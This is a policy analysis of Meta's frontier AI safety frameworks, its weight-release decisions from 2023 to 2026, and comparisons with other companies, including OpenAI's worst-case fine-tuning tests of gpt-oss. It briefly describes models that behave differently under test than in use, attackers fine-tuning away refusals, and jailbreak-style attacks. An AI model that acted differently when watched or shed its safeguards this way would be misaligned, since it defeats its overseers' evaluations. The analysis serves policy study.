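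Meta may release a moderate-risk model, which gives no significant help with any scenario. A high-risk model gives significant help but not enough to carry a scenario out, and Meta does not release it externally unless it can first reduce the risk to moderate. Meta stops developing a critical-risk model, which would "uniquely enable" a scenario and whose risk Meta cannot reduce in the setting where it plans to use the model.

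Under the definition of "uniquely enable", the scenario must be one that "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means a model is not critical if a rival's model could do the same job. A company that stays slightly behind the leaders would hardly ever reach the threshold, and two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's to argue that its own is not critical.

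Meta also left itself a way to lower a critical rating. After pausing development, it would look for other barriers that could keep the scenario from leading to catastrophe. For example, a model might let amateurs produce a dangerous agent, but Meta might conclude that they would still be unable to spread it. Meta could then add spreading to its list of scenarios, test the model again and lower its rating to high. That is defensible as a way of learning about a threat, but it lets a company change the test after a model has failed it. The model would still have to meet the rule for high-risk models before release.

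### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of the policy. It adds a third area of risk, loss of control, which covers models that people can no longer reliably test or monitor. One of its four new scenarios is a model that behaves differently in tests than in use. The framework keeps the three ratings but gives them new definitions and consequences.

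| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate** (version 2: "moderate or lower") | No significant help with any scenario | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario |
| Security | Depends on the release strategy | Depends on the deployment strategy |
| Consequence | Release | Deploy |
| **High** | Significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
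| Security | Access for a core research team; protection against hacking and theft | Heightened access controls; protection against theft and tampering |
| Consequence | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| **Critical** | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
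| Security | Access for a small number of experts; protection as far as feasible and "commercially practicable" | Heightened access controls, with the same limit |
| Consequence | Stop development | Develop only if the risks are acceptable; deploy only once safeguards reduce them to moderate or lower |

Meta's 2025 and 2026 rules are closer than their labels, although the change from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" looks like a retreat. The 2025 version let Meta resume work on a critical model once it had "identified" adequate safeguards. The 2026 version sets a higher bar, requiring Meta to define, implement and validate them first. The 2025 label "do not release" was also less absolute than it sounds, because it came with an instruction to bring the risk down to moderate, after which Meta could presumably release the model. The default changed most. Meta used to tell its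 staff to halt unless they found a solution, and now it tells them to proceed if they have one. The difference could matter when the evidence is unclear and a launch date is near.

The threshold became easier to reach. To "substantially contribute", a model only has to be a material factor in an outcome, regardless of what other models can do. According to Meta's change log, this standard replaces "uniquely enable" for both high and critical, but the 2025 definition of high already relied on "significant uplift", so the change affects the critical rating more. A model can now be rated critical because of what it might do during development, before anyone outside Meta has used it. The other route to a critical rating still uses "uniquely enable".

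Meta also changed what it compares a model with. In 2025, an outcome counted only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools. Under the 2026 version, the test is whether people could achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This partly addresses NTIA's concern that each new open-weight model raises the baseline for the next, because an outcome can now count even if earlier models already made it achievable. But in Meta's definition of an uplift study, the control group may still use existing AI models. A model no better than its rivals could show little uplift in such a study, even if all of them were dangerous.

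Some of the scenarios are also broader. The 2025 hacking scenario involved a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection, while the 2026 one requires only the defences typical of that kind of network. Overall, version 2 puts more models into the upper ratings and gives Meta more freedom to proceed with them.

### Security "insofar as commercially practicable"

In both versions, the words "commercially practicable" apply only to critical models. Read literally, this means that unreasonable cost limits Meta's duty to protect a critical model but not its duty to protect a high-risk one, which is less dangerous. Meta does not explain why. Perhaps it assumed that a critical model would attract the strongest state attackers, against whom RAND thought no company could fully defend itself in 2024. But the same sentence already limits the duty to what is "technically feasible", which would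 cover that case. The commercial limit also lets Meta weigh the cost of security against its own business interests, although other people would bear most of the harm from a theft. A company that could not afford to guard such a model could delete the weights, but neither table lists this option.

Version 2 is also less specific about who may access the weights. The 2025 table limited access to a core research team for high-risk models and a small number of experts for critical ones. Meta replaced both limits with "protocols for heightened access controls", which senior staff oversee for critical models. Meta also added protection against tampering and promised to keep a baseline of security controls for the frontier models it releases, but it does not list those controls.

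For chemical and biological risks, Meta defines a critical model partly as one that could meaningfully help an attacker even before full deployment, for instance through stolen weights. Applied strictly, this would make almost every high-risk model critical, since a thief could remove its safeguards. Meta presumably considers how likely theft is, in which case the rating depends on Meta's security as well as on the model.

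### Who decides

Under the 2025 framework, the research or product teams and reviewers from several departments assessed a model's remaining risk, and then "a leadership team" decided whether to release it. Meta did not identify the leadership team's members.

Under Version 2, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, and either can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve a model. Deployment also requires the approval of the Chief AI Officer, whom the Director works under. Naming these posts makes it much clearer whom to hold responsible, but the final decision rests with an executive who presumably also has to deliver successful models.

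Meta's governance staff review how the company follows its procedures, and its board oversees compliance. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate. However, every report goes to the Chief AI Officer and the Director as well as the governance staff, so the people who approved a release will receive complaints about it. Outside experts help with testing when Meta considers it appropriate, but nobody outside the company can veto a release.

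### How the rules treat open and closed release

In 2025, Meta planned each model's tests around its intended release, and said it intended "to continue to openly release models". Some of the safeguards it listed, such as filtering misuse and blocking users in certain countries, work only while Meta runs the model itself. Its 2025 rules barred the external release of high-risk models, but they defined a model that runs only inside Meta's products as a "closed deployment", separate from external release, so Meta could arguably have put a high-risk model into WhatsApp while refusing to publish its weights.

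Version 2 removes the stated intention to keep publishing and covers every form of access. Meta's announcement confirmed that it applies the same standards to open models, models behind an API and closed products, but its tests depend on what attackers can do with the model. For a closed model, Meta considers people who can only send it requests, using the best known tricks for getting around its refusals. For an open-weight model, or an API that allows fine-tuning, it also considers people who can train the model further.

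One model can therefore get two ratings. Under its rules on hacking, Meta starts with simple security puzzles, each aimed at a single target with few defences, and measures how often the model solves one within ten attempts. A model that stays below 75 per cent in every category is rated moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75 per cent in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta may not deploy it in that form before running harder tests, such as an attack on a network of several machines. Suppose a model never gets above 70 per cent through an API but reaches 80 per cent in one category after fine-tuning. Meta could offer it at once as a service without fine-tuning, but would have to run the harder tests before publishing the weights.

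Security for a model with a moderate or lower rating depends on how Meta will deploy it. This makes some sense, because Meta has less reason to spend heavily on guarding a harmless file that anyone can download next month than on guarding the same file if it planned to sell access for years. But Meta may change its plans, and a leak would take away its option to keep the model private. The baseline controls in version 2 should reduce this risk, depending on what they are.

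### Publishing a high-risk model or offering it as a service

Under version 2, Meta rates a model as high risk if, without safeguards, it could substantially help a small, untrained group with the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Meta then tightens access to the weights, whatever it plans to do with them, and has to show that the risk remaining after safeguards is moderate or lower for its chosen form of release.

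To offer the model as a service, Meta can train it to refuse dangerous requests, add filters to catch unsafe answers, and monitor how customers use it. As an example of the evidence it expects, Meta says the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of test questions called BioTIER, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. Meta describes these figures as illustrative, may raise them for more capable models, and requires other strong evidence that the safeguards work. If the reviewers are satisfied, the Chief AI Officer can approve the launch, and Meta publishes a safety report. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 this way in July 2026, reporting that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area.

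To publish the weights, Meta must also train the model further on the dangerous subject, to estimate how capable a determined user could make it. It must then consider attackers who can do the same. Filters, monitoring and a good BioTIER score give little assurance once outsiders have the weights, so Meta would need a safeguard that survives further training. It might, for instance, leave the dangerous material out of the training data and show that users could not easily put the knowledge back. Otherwise the risk stays high, and version 2 would allow the service but not the publication of the weights.

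This is the closest thing in any of these documents to a real limit on publishing weights, but Version 2 gives no figure for how much further training a safeguard must withstand, so Meta has to judge that for itself.

Approval for one form of release, closed or open, does not carry over to the other. Meta assessed Muse Spark's remaining risk only for deployment within Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that coordinates several AI agents, limits its "moderate or lower" rating in the same way. If Meta later moved a model from closed deployment to open release, version 2 would require it to update the safety report.

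### The Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, uses the policy's current name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which came about six months after version 2. The announcement does not identify any change to the thresholds. Meta wrote that it had tested the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", which fits the structure of the April text. Version 2 committed Meta to justifying each revision in a change log, so any new thresholds should appear there with reasons.

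Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, saying that open weights carry their own "considerations". This fits version 2's separate treatment of open release. The useful evidence is how well the safeguards hold up after fine-tuning, but the announcement describes them as strong only in general terms and leaves the detailed results to the model's documentation.

### What came from the 2023 clause

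Neither the 2025 nor the April 2026 version cites the White House commitments. The 2025 version cites the May 2024 pledge as its basis, and the 2026 version cites no outside pledge.

Parts of the weight security clause reappear without the citation. The access limits in the 2025 table resemble the clause's duty to restrict weights to people whose jobs require them, but Meta based its limits on how dangerous a model is. Version 2's baseline protects weights against "internal and external threat actors", which covers insiders but does not commit Meta to a programme for detecting them. Neither version describes weights as core intellectual property.

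Meta's and the White House's definitions of a frontier model match more closely. The 2025 framework's list of terms covered only models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", almost the same test as the White House's in July 2023. Its introduction used a broader phrase, "match or exceed", so it was unclear whether the framework covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. This mattered because Meta was usually close behind the leaders. Version 2 also covers any general-purpose model likely to be more capable than Meta's own existing ones in a single area of catastrophic risk, and any model trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The comparison with Meta's own models resembles the September 2023 wording, which Meta did not sign. The single-area test also covers a model that is unusually good at hacking but unremarkable overall, which the July wording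 probably left out.

Under the clause, Meta must guard an in-scope model because its weights are unreleased, even if the model is harmless, whereas Meta's own framework calls for tighter security as a model becomes more dangerous. A harmless model that beat every rival would get the clause's full protection until Meta published it, but the framework would guarantee it only baseline protection.

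## What Meta published and withheld from 2023 to 2026

For more than two and a half years after signing the White House commitments, Meta published the weights of every major language model it launched. It stopped in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which it offered only through its own products and to a few partners. By October it was publishing the weights of some models and withholding those of others. It launched a closed model, Muse Wonder, on a Monday and published the weights of a weaker one, Muse Spark Open, that Thursday.

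The table covers Meta's main models after Llama 2. The ratings are Meta's own and did not exist before February 2025. Since April 2026, Meta has rated models both with and without their safeguards.

| Model | Standing when announced | Weights | Reason Meta gave | Meta's risk rating | Pledge cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Behind the leaders | Published | Openness makes products better and safer | None yet | Unclear |
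| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Close to the leaders | Published | Openness spreads power and is safer | None yet | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | Well behind the leader | Published | Openness drives innovation | Moderate, by implication | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (previewed April 2025) | Ahead of some leading models on some tests, according to Meta | Never published | Still in training | None published | Unclear |
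| Muse Spark (April 2026) | In the top five | Withheld | None at launch; later, biological risk | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | No |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Far behind, but strong for its size | Published | People should be able to run AI themselves | Moderate or lower | Not in Zuckerberg's essay that day |
| Muse Wonder (12 October 2026) | Meta's strongest, behind the best rivals | Withheld | Security and performance | High not ruled out before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Unclear |
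| Muse Spark Open (15 October 2026) | Best American open-weight model, behind some Chinese ones | Published | Benefits for everyone, and for safety research | Met Meta's thresholds for release | No |

### The Llama years

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and said it was still training a version with more than 400 billion. It published that version as Llama 3.1 405B a year and two days after the White House ceremony. Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". This was a fair description, since the model scored only slightly below the best closed ones. It was the release the pledge was most likely to slow, but whether the pledge covered it depends on how one reads the scope rule.

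Zuckerberg had a business reason for publishing. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving Llama away did not cost it revenue as it would have cost OpenAI or Anthropic. He also argued, in Time's summary, that companies and governments with a lot of computing power could use their own AI to police smaller actors who misused open models, as long as everyone had access to similar generations of models. This is plausible for spam or hacking, where defenders can run the same software on more machines, but much less plausible for a biological attack, because computing power doesn't manufacture or distribute a vaccine.

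In April 2025, Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion weights and was still in training. Meta had used Behemoth to help train the smaller models, and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several maths and science tests. The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta never published Behemoth's weights.

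According to Fortune (2026), critics also accused Meta of manipulating Llama 4's test results, and a Meta executive denied that the company had trained on the test questions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception among users and in independent rankings as "middling".

As far as outsiders can tell, Meta withheld Behemoth because it was disappointing, not because it was dangerous. But it was probably stronger than anything on the market in July 2023, so if the frontier stayed fixed at that date, the pledge's weight security clause covered it. Meta never released the weights, so its duty to protect them never ended. Behemoth may be the Llama model the pledge has covered longest, although the pledge had nothing to do with keeping it private.

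### The July 2025 letter

In the summer of 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. At the end of July, Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning a very capable AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that its benefits should be shared as broadly as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

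Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. Zuckerberg did not say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish, or mention withholding any particular model.

Meta had already told NTIA in March 2024 that not every model should be open, and its February 2025 framework barred it from releasing high-risk models. But by July 2025, Meta was spending heavily to build models that might actually be rated high risk. The letter also came three months after Llama 4, when Meta had a commercial reason to rethink its strategy. The letter's timing fits either a safety motive or a commercial one, and its text doesn't show which motivated Meta.

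### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It scored 52 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, that put it in the top five, just behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the first of Meta's leading language models without open weights. The Decoder called it Meta's first AI model without them, but Meta had already withheld the weights of others, such as the speech generator Audiobox.

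Meta gave no reason in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) for keeping the model's weights private. It described the model as "purpose-built" for its own products, offered selected partners a private preview through an API, and said it hoped to open-source future versions. The Next Web (2026) noted that Meta was presenting the decision to withhold the weights as temporary.

Wang later gave a reason, telling Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", above all biological risk, as quoted in telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Meta's safety report, published that April, supports his account because Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards.

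The same report has a result that complicates the explanation. Meta tested Muse Spark on three sets of tasks that an attacker would have to get through to use a chemical or biological weapon, and compared it with three unnamed open-weight models. The strongest of these did about as well as Muse Spark:

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model | The other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
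| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 and 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 and 33.0 |

Anyone could already download a model that was better than Muse Spark on the biological tasks and equal to it on the operational ones. By the marginal-risk argument Meta made to NTIA two years earlier, publishing Muse Spark would have added little to the biological danger. A high rating was reasonable under the April 2026 framework, in which ratings don't depend on what other models can do. Meta's safety case for keeping Muse Spark closed therefore relies on a framework it adopted the same month.

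Meta's assessment left out the malicious fine-tuning tests that it would also have needed to approve publication, so Meta must have planned a closed release before it finished testing. This fits Wang's account, in which the warning signs appeared early, but it also fits the possibility that Meta chose a closed product for business reasons and designed its tests to match.

### Muse Glimmer and the August 2026 essay

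On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, its first such release in more than a year. The model has 30 billion weights, which Meta compressed to under 20 gigabytes so that the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta trained it on data generated by Muse Spark. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that in Meta's own tests, Muse Glimmer beat two rivals of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, on half of the benchmarks.

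Meta used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Unlike Llama's licence, it has no limit on the size of the user's company and no list of forbidden uses, the two restrictions that OSI had objected to in 2023.

In the model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta writes that the model is not "Frontier AI" under its framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas. The biological rating seems reasonable, since the model scored below Gemma 4, which was already public, on three tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skill.

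The other two ratings are less well supported. Meta inferred that Muse Glimmer's hacking and loss-of-control risks were moderate or lower because Muse Spark, a stronger model, had received that rating. But Muse Spark was rated as a closed product that outsiders could not fine-tune, while Muse Glimmer's weights are public. The inference is probably right, since Muse Spark was well behind its rivals at hacking, but Meta did not apply its framework's distinction between open and closed release.

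On the same day, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay on Meta's website. His central claim is that safety comes from a balance of power, and that no single AI can be good for everyone because people's values conflict. He argues that trials would become unfair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, he says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would fix the flaws first.

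The argument relies heavily on the analogy to courts, which fits computer security less well. A trial has two sides and a judge, but a hacker needs only one unpatched system, and a hospital that cannot take its systems offline may not patch for months even if an AI has found the flaw. Zuckerberg partly concedes this, since he wants the leading companies to help the government secure critical systems first and to share "intermediate training checkpoints" with it before training ends. These checkpoints are unreleased weights, which the 2023 clause was meant to protect, but he does not mention the pledge or discuss how the government would keep them safe.

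He is more cautious about biology, where he sees few precedents. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. If AI-assisted attacks begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". That is a poor plan for published weights, because Meta could not take back a model already used in an attack.

In the essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new AI unit was up and running. He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. He wrote that nobody, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. The directors would be a check on the Chief AI Officer, who has the final say under the April framework, though Zuckerberg acknowledges that he still controls Meta.

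### Two releases in one week

In August, Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026). *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market. If Meta meant what it said, it was about to publish its best model, as it had in the Llama years.

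It took just over nine weeks, and by then the model was no longer Meta's best. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Wang called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any Chinese model, and that Meta had not decided whether to publish the new model's weights. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October.

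Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder was high risk for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower with them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta claimed leading results on tests of coding, memory and work as an agent. Artificial Analysis was less impressed. In November it gave Muse Wonder 44 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. (The firm has presumably rescaled its index since April, when the first Muse Spark got 52.)

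On 15 October, Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, twice as many as the largest Llama it released. The model uses only 42 billion of them for each token, and Meta showed it running on two linked desktop computers. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2 and added more safety training so that the model would stay safe without the guardrails of Meta's services.

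In Meta's tests, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of how well models work as agents. That was about twice the score of Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. On a coding test, it scored 76.4, behind three Chinese open-weight models, the best of which, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 85. It beat all of them on a test of choosing the right software tools. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin. He estimated that without it and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

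Wang explained the split between the two October models to Bloomberg. He said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). It's unclear what he meant by "performance", but he may have meant that Meta wants to keep the lead its best model gives it.

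This rule is hard to square with the August essay, where Zuckerberg wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading companies training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". People can use Muse Wonder, so Meta is not quite keeping it for itself. But Meta can still change the price, alter the model or withdraw it, and an argument about the balance of power should account for who has that control.

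### Looking for the pledge in these decisions

Meta did not cite the 2023 commitments in its launch posts for Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open, in either of the first two versions of its release policy, or in Zuckerberg's August essay. It is unclear whether it cited them when it launched the Llama models or Muse Wonder. It did tell the British government in October 2023 and NTIA in March 2024 how it was keeping them, both times after a government had asked about its policies. Meta seems to have used the pledge mainly to explain its policies to officials.

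A launch post that doesn't mention the pledge is weak evidence that Meta didn't consider it, though. Companies write such posts to promote a product, and few would list every promise they had considered. Meta reports that its legal, policy, risk and compliance teams helped review Muse Spark and checked whether its safeguards met "applicable legal and policy requirements". Someone in that review could have raised the White House pledge, but only Meta's internal records would show it.

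Meta's releases are better evidence of the pledge's effect than its written statements. If the pledge had held Meta back, the company would probably have published less, or published weaker models, in the year or two after July 2023. Instead, its largest open-weight model grew from 70 billion weights to 405 billion in a year, and the gap between its models and the best closed ones nearly disappeared. Meta did not launch a leading model without its weights until 32 months after the signing, although the pledge took effect "immediately".

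Meta was already withholding some models before it signed the White House pledge. It had kept back the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and in June 2023 it announced Voicebox, a speech model, but declined to release it because of the risk of misuse. It handled Audiobox in much the same way that November, after signing.

A list of public releases cannot show every effect the pledge may have had. Meta may have trained a model, decided that the pledge made publishing it awkward, and never disclosed that it existed. The pledge could also have changed how Meta guarded or tested its models without changing which ones it published.

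### Explanations that fit the dates better

Poor performance explains well why Meta withheld Behemoth. It may also explain part of the long gap before Muse Glimmer, since Meta spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and had nothing new worth publishing. Meta reported in a technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that the rebuilt process could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. But weak results can't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed, since it was the best model Meta had made.

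Safety findings could explain why Meta withheld the weights of the first Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta had recorded a high risk rating in tests before the launch, and its own rules required more evidence before it could publish the weights. Safety findings explain October less well, when Meta published Muse Spark Open, a more capable successor, just over six months after withholding the first model. Muse Spark Open comes from a later version of the same family, and in July Meta had been unable to rule out high biological and hacking risks, before safeguards, for version 1.1.

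Meta attributes the change to additional safety training. That could be a sufficient explanation if the training survives fine-tuning. Meta promised a full evaluation report on the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would be harder to undo than safety training, but Meta had already done that for the first Muse Spark, so it cannot account for the change by itself. If the safeguards did not improve a great deal between April and October, something other than safety must have influenced Meta's decision.

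Competition is the most likely reason for Meta's return to open weights, which it announced three and a half weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. Lambert ranks Kimi K3 among the best open-weight models. Zuckerberg argued in the August essay that America and its allies should lead in open-source AI, and Nolan suggested in an August article that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. By then the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so Meta lost little by publishing a slightly weaker one, and doing so gave American developers a domestic alternative.

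Commercial motives also fit Meta's choices. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued for openness on the grounds that Meta had no model sales to lose. By July 2026 it had something to lose, because it was offering Muse Spark 1.1 to developers through an API. In the August essay he wrote that even "a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 early that month and published the weights about ten weeks later.

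The licence for Muse Spark Open similarly restricts companies that would compete with Meta's own API. Riley reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in a year. Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing. The licence also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses, as Llama 2's did.

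The influence of cost on these decisions is harder to test. Meta warned NTIA in 2024 that the price of training might one day make it unwise to publish weights, and its spending has grown enormously since. But Meta published the most expensive model it had trained by 2024, and has since published one with twice as many weights. Cost alone doesn't explain its decisions, because it published Muse Spark Open but withheld the smaller Muse Glimmer.

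No single explanation covers all eight models. The best explanation is probably that Meta published its strongest models while it was behind its competitors and had nothing to sell, then began withholding them once it had a competitive product. Safety findings gave it another reason to withhold models in April 2026, and may be the main reason Muse Wonder is closed. The pledge does not help explain when Meta published or withheld any of the models.

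### Companies that never signed

Companies that did not sign the pledge give the closest available indication of what Meta would have done without signing. The comparison is useful but rough, because these companies differ from Meta in size, country and business.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu never signed the pledge, and they have regularly published the weights of their best models. Meta signed it but also regularly published the weights of its best models until 2025. All four were trying to catch up with American companies that sold closed models, and free weights are a quick way for a challenger to win users.

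Mistral, the French company that had released Mixtral over BitTorrent, did not sign either. It began mixing open and closed models in February 2024, when it launched Mistral Large as a paid service with private weights. Meta adopted a similar mix two years later. In October 2026, Mistral announced the scores of Mistral Large 4 before publishing its weights, and Lambert observed that Meta had published the weights of a better model first.

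xAI's policy is the closest match to Meta's present one, as both companies keep their best model private and publish the weights of an older one. Meta had promised the White House to protect its unreleased weights, but xAI, which Elon Musk announced in the same month as the White House ceremony, never signed the commitments. xAI published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, days before announcing a stronger version, and those of a Grok 2 model in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after launching Muse Wonder.

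## Other signatories that publish weights

Meta was unusual among the companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 because it published model weights. Stability AI, which was already giving away its image generators, signed that September, along with IBM, Nvidia, Cohere and Salesforce, all of which have published weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed alongside Meta, have each published some since. At least nine of the sixteen signatories have therefore published weights.

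### What each company keeps private

| Release practice | Signatories | What the weight security clause protects |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes its strongest models | Stability AI, IBM, Nvidia, Cohere; Meta until 2025 | Each new best model, until publication |
| Publishes smaller models, keeps the strongest closed | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Meta since 2026 | The strongest models, with no end date |
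| Publishes none of its main models | Anthropic, Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Inflection | Every in-scope model, with no end date |

Most of these groupings are based on what the companies released in 2024 and 2025, and a company can move between groups, as Meta did. The groupings omit Palantir and Scale AI because neither is mainly a model developer. Salesforce is hard to place because it has published small language models, such as XGen-7B a few months before it signed, but earns its money from business software.

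The companies that publish their strongest models mostly make their money from other products and services. IBM, which releases its Granite models under a standard open-source licence, sells software and consulting. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and sells chips that run other companies' models too. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models could raise Nvidia's chip sales. Stability AI depends more on its models, and it has sometimes sold access to them before publishing the weights. It offered Stable Diffusion 3 through an API in April 2024, published the weights of a medium-sized version in June, and published those of a larger successor in October. The September 2023 wording compares a model with the company's own best, so the clause would have covered the stronger models during those months.

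Cohere published the weights of its Command R+ model for non-commercial use and charged businesses that wanted to use it. The pledge's clause on protecting weights stopped applying to them once Cohere released them, although the company still expected to make money from the model. From then on, it had only its licence to stop businesses from using the model without paying.

The clause fits Google, Microsoft and OpenAI much better. Google has published the Gemma models since February 2024 but keeps the stronger Gemini models private. Microsoft publishes the small Phi models but kept the larger MAI-1-preview, launched in August 2025, closed. A thief would want the strongest models, and the clause covers them for as long as the company keeps them private. The small models fall outside the clause unless "frontier" means the frontier as of July 2023, in which case it covered several of them until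 they were published.

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. For such a company, the clause covers everything important it builds, and the public could get the weights only if someone stole them.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. On 11 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the following week's planned launch to allow more safety tests. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Gizmodo reported. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

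OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights. According to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's paid models, on core reasoning tests. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that the company was still keeping "its most valuable IP under wraps", wording close to the clause's "core intellectual property".

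According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the usual tests were not enough because OpenAI could not add safeguards or "revoke access" once attackers had fine-tuned the model for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study behind the release, criticised other developers for estimating harm from how often a model refuses unsafe requests, citing Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 papers as examples. A refusal rate describes the version that the company releases, which attackers can alter by fine-tuning.

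The researchers therefore took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They easily altered the model so that it refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

OpenAI compared the results with its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and lower on the others. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill, and worse than o3 at hacking.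 OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate for deciding whether to release weights. Its main weakness is that it measures what OpenAI's researchers achieved with 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available when people have better methods.

The study also has a discouraging result for companies that hope to make a model safe to publish by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half when training gpt-oss, but the model still performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Removing far more of the data might work better.

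### A baseline that moved during the tests

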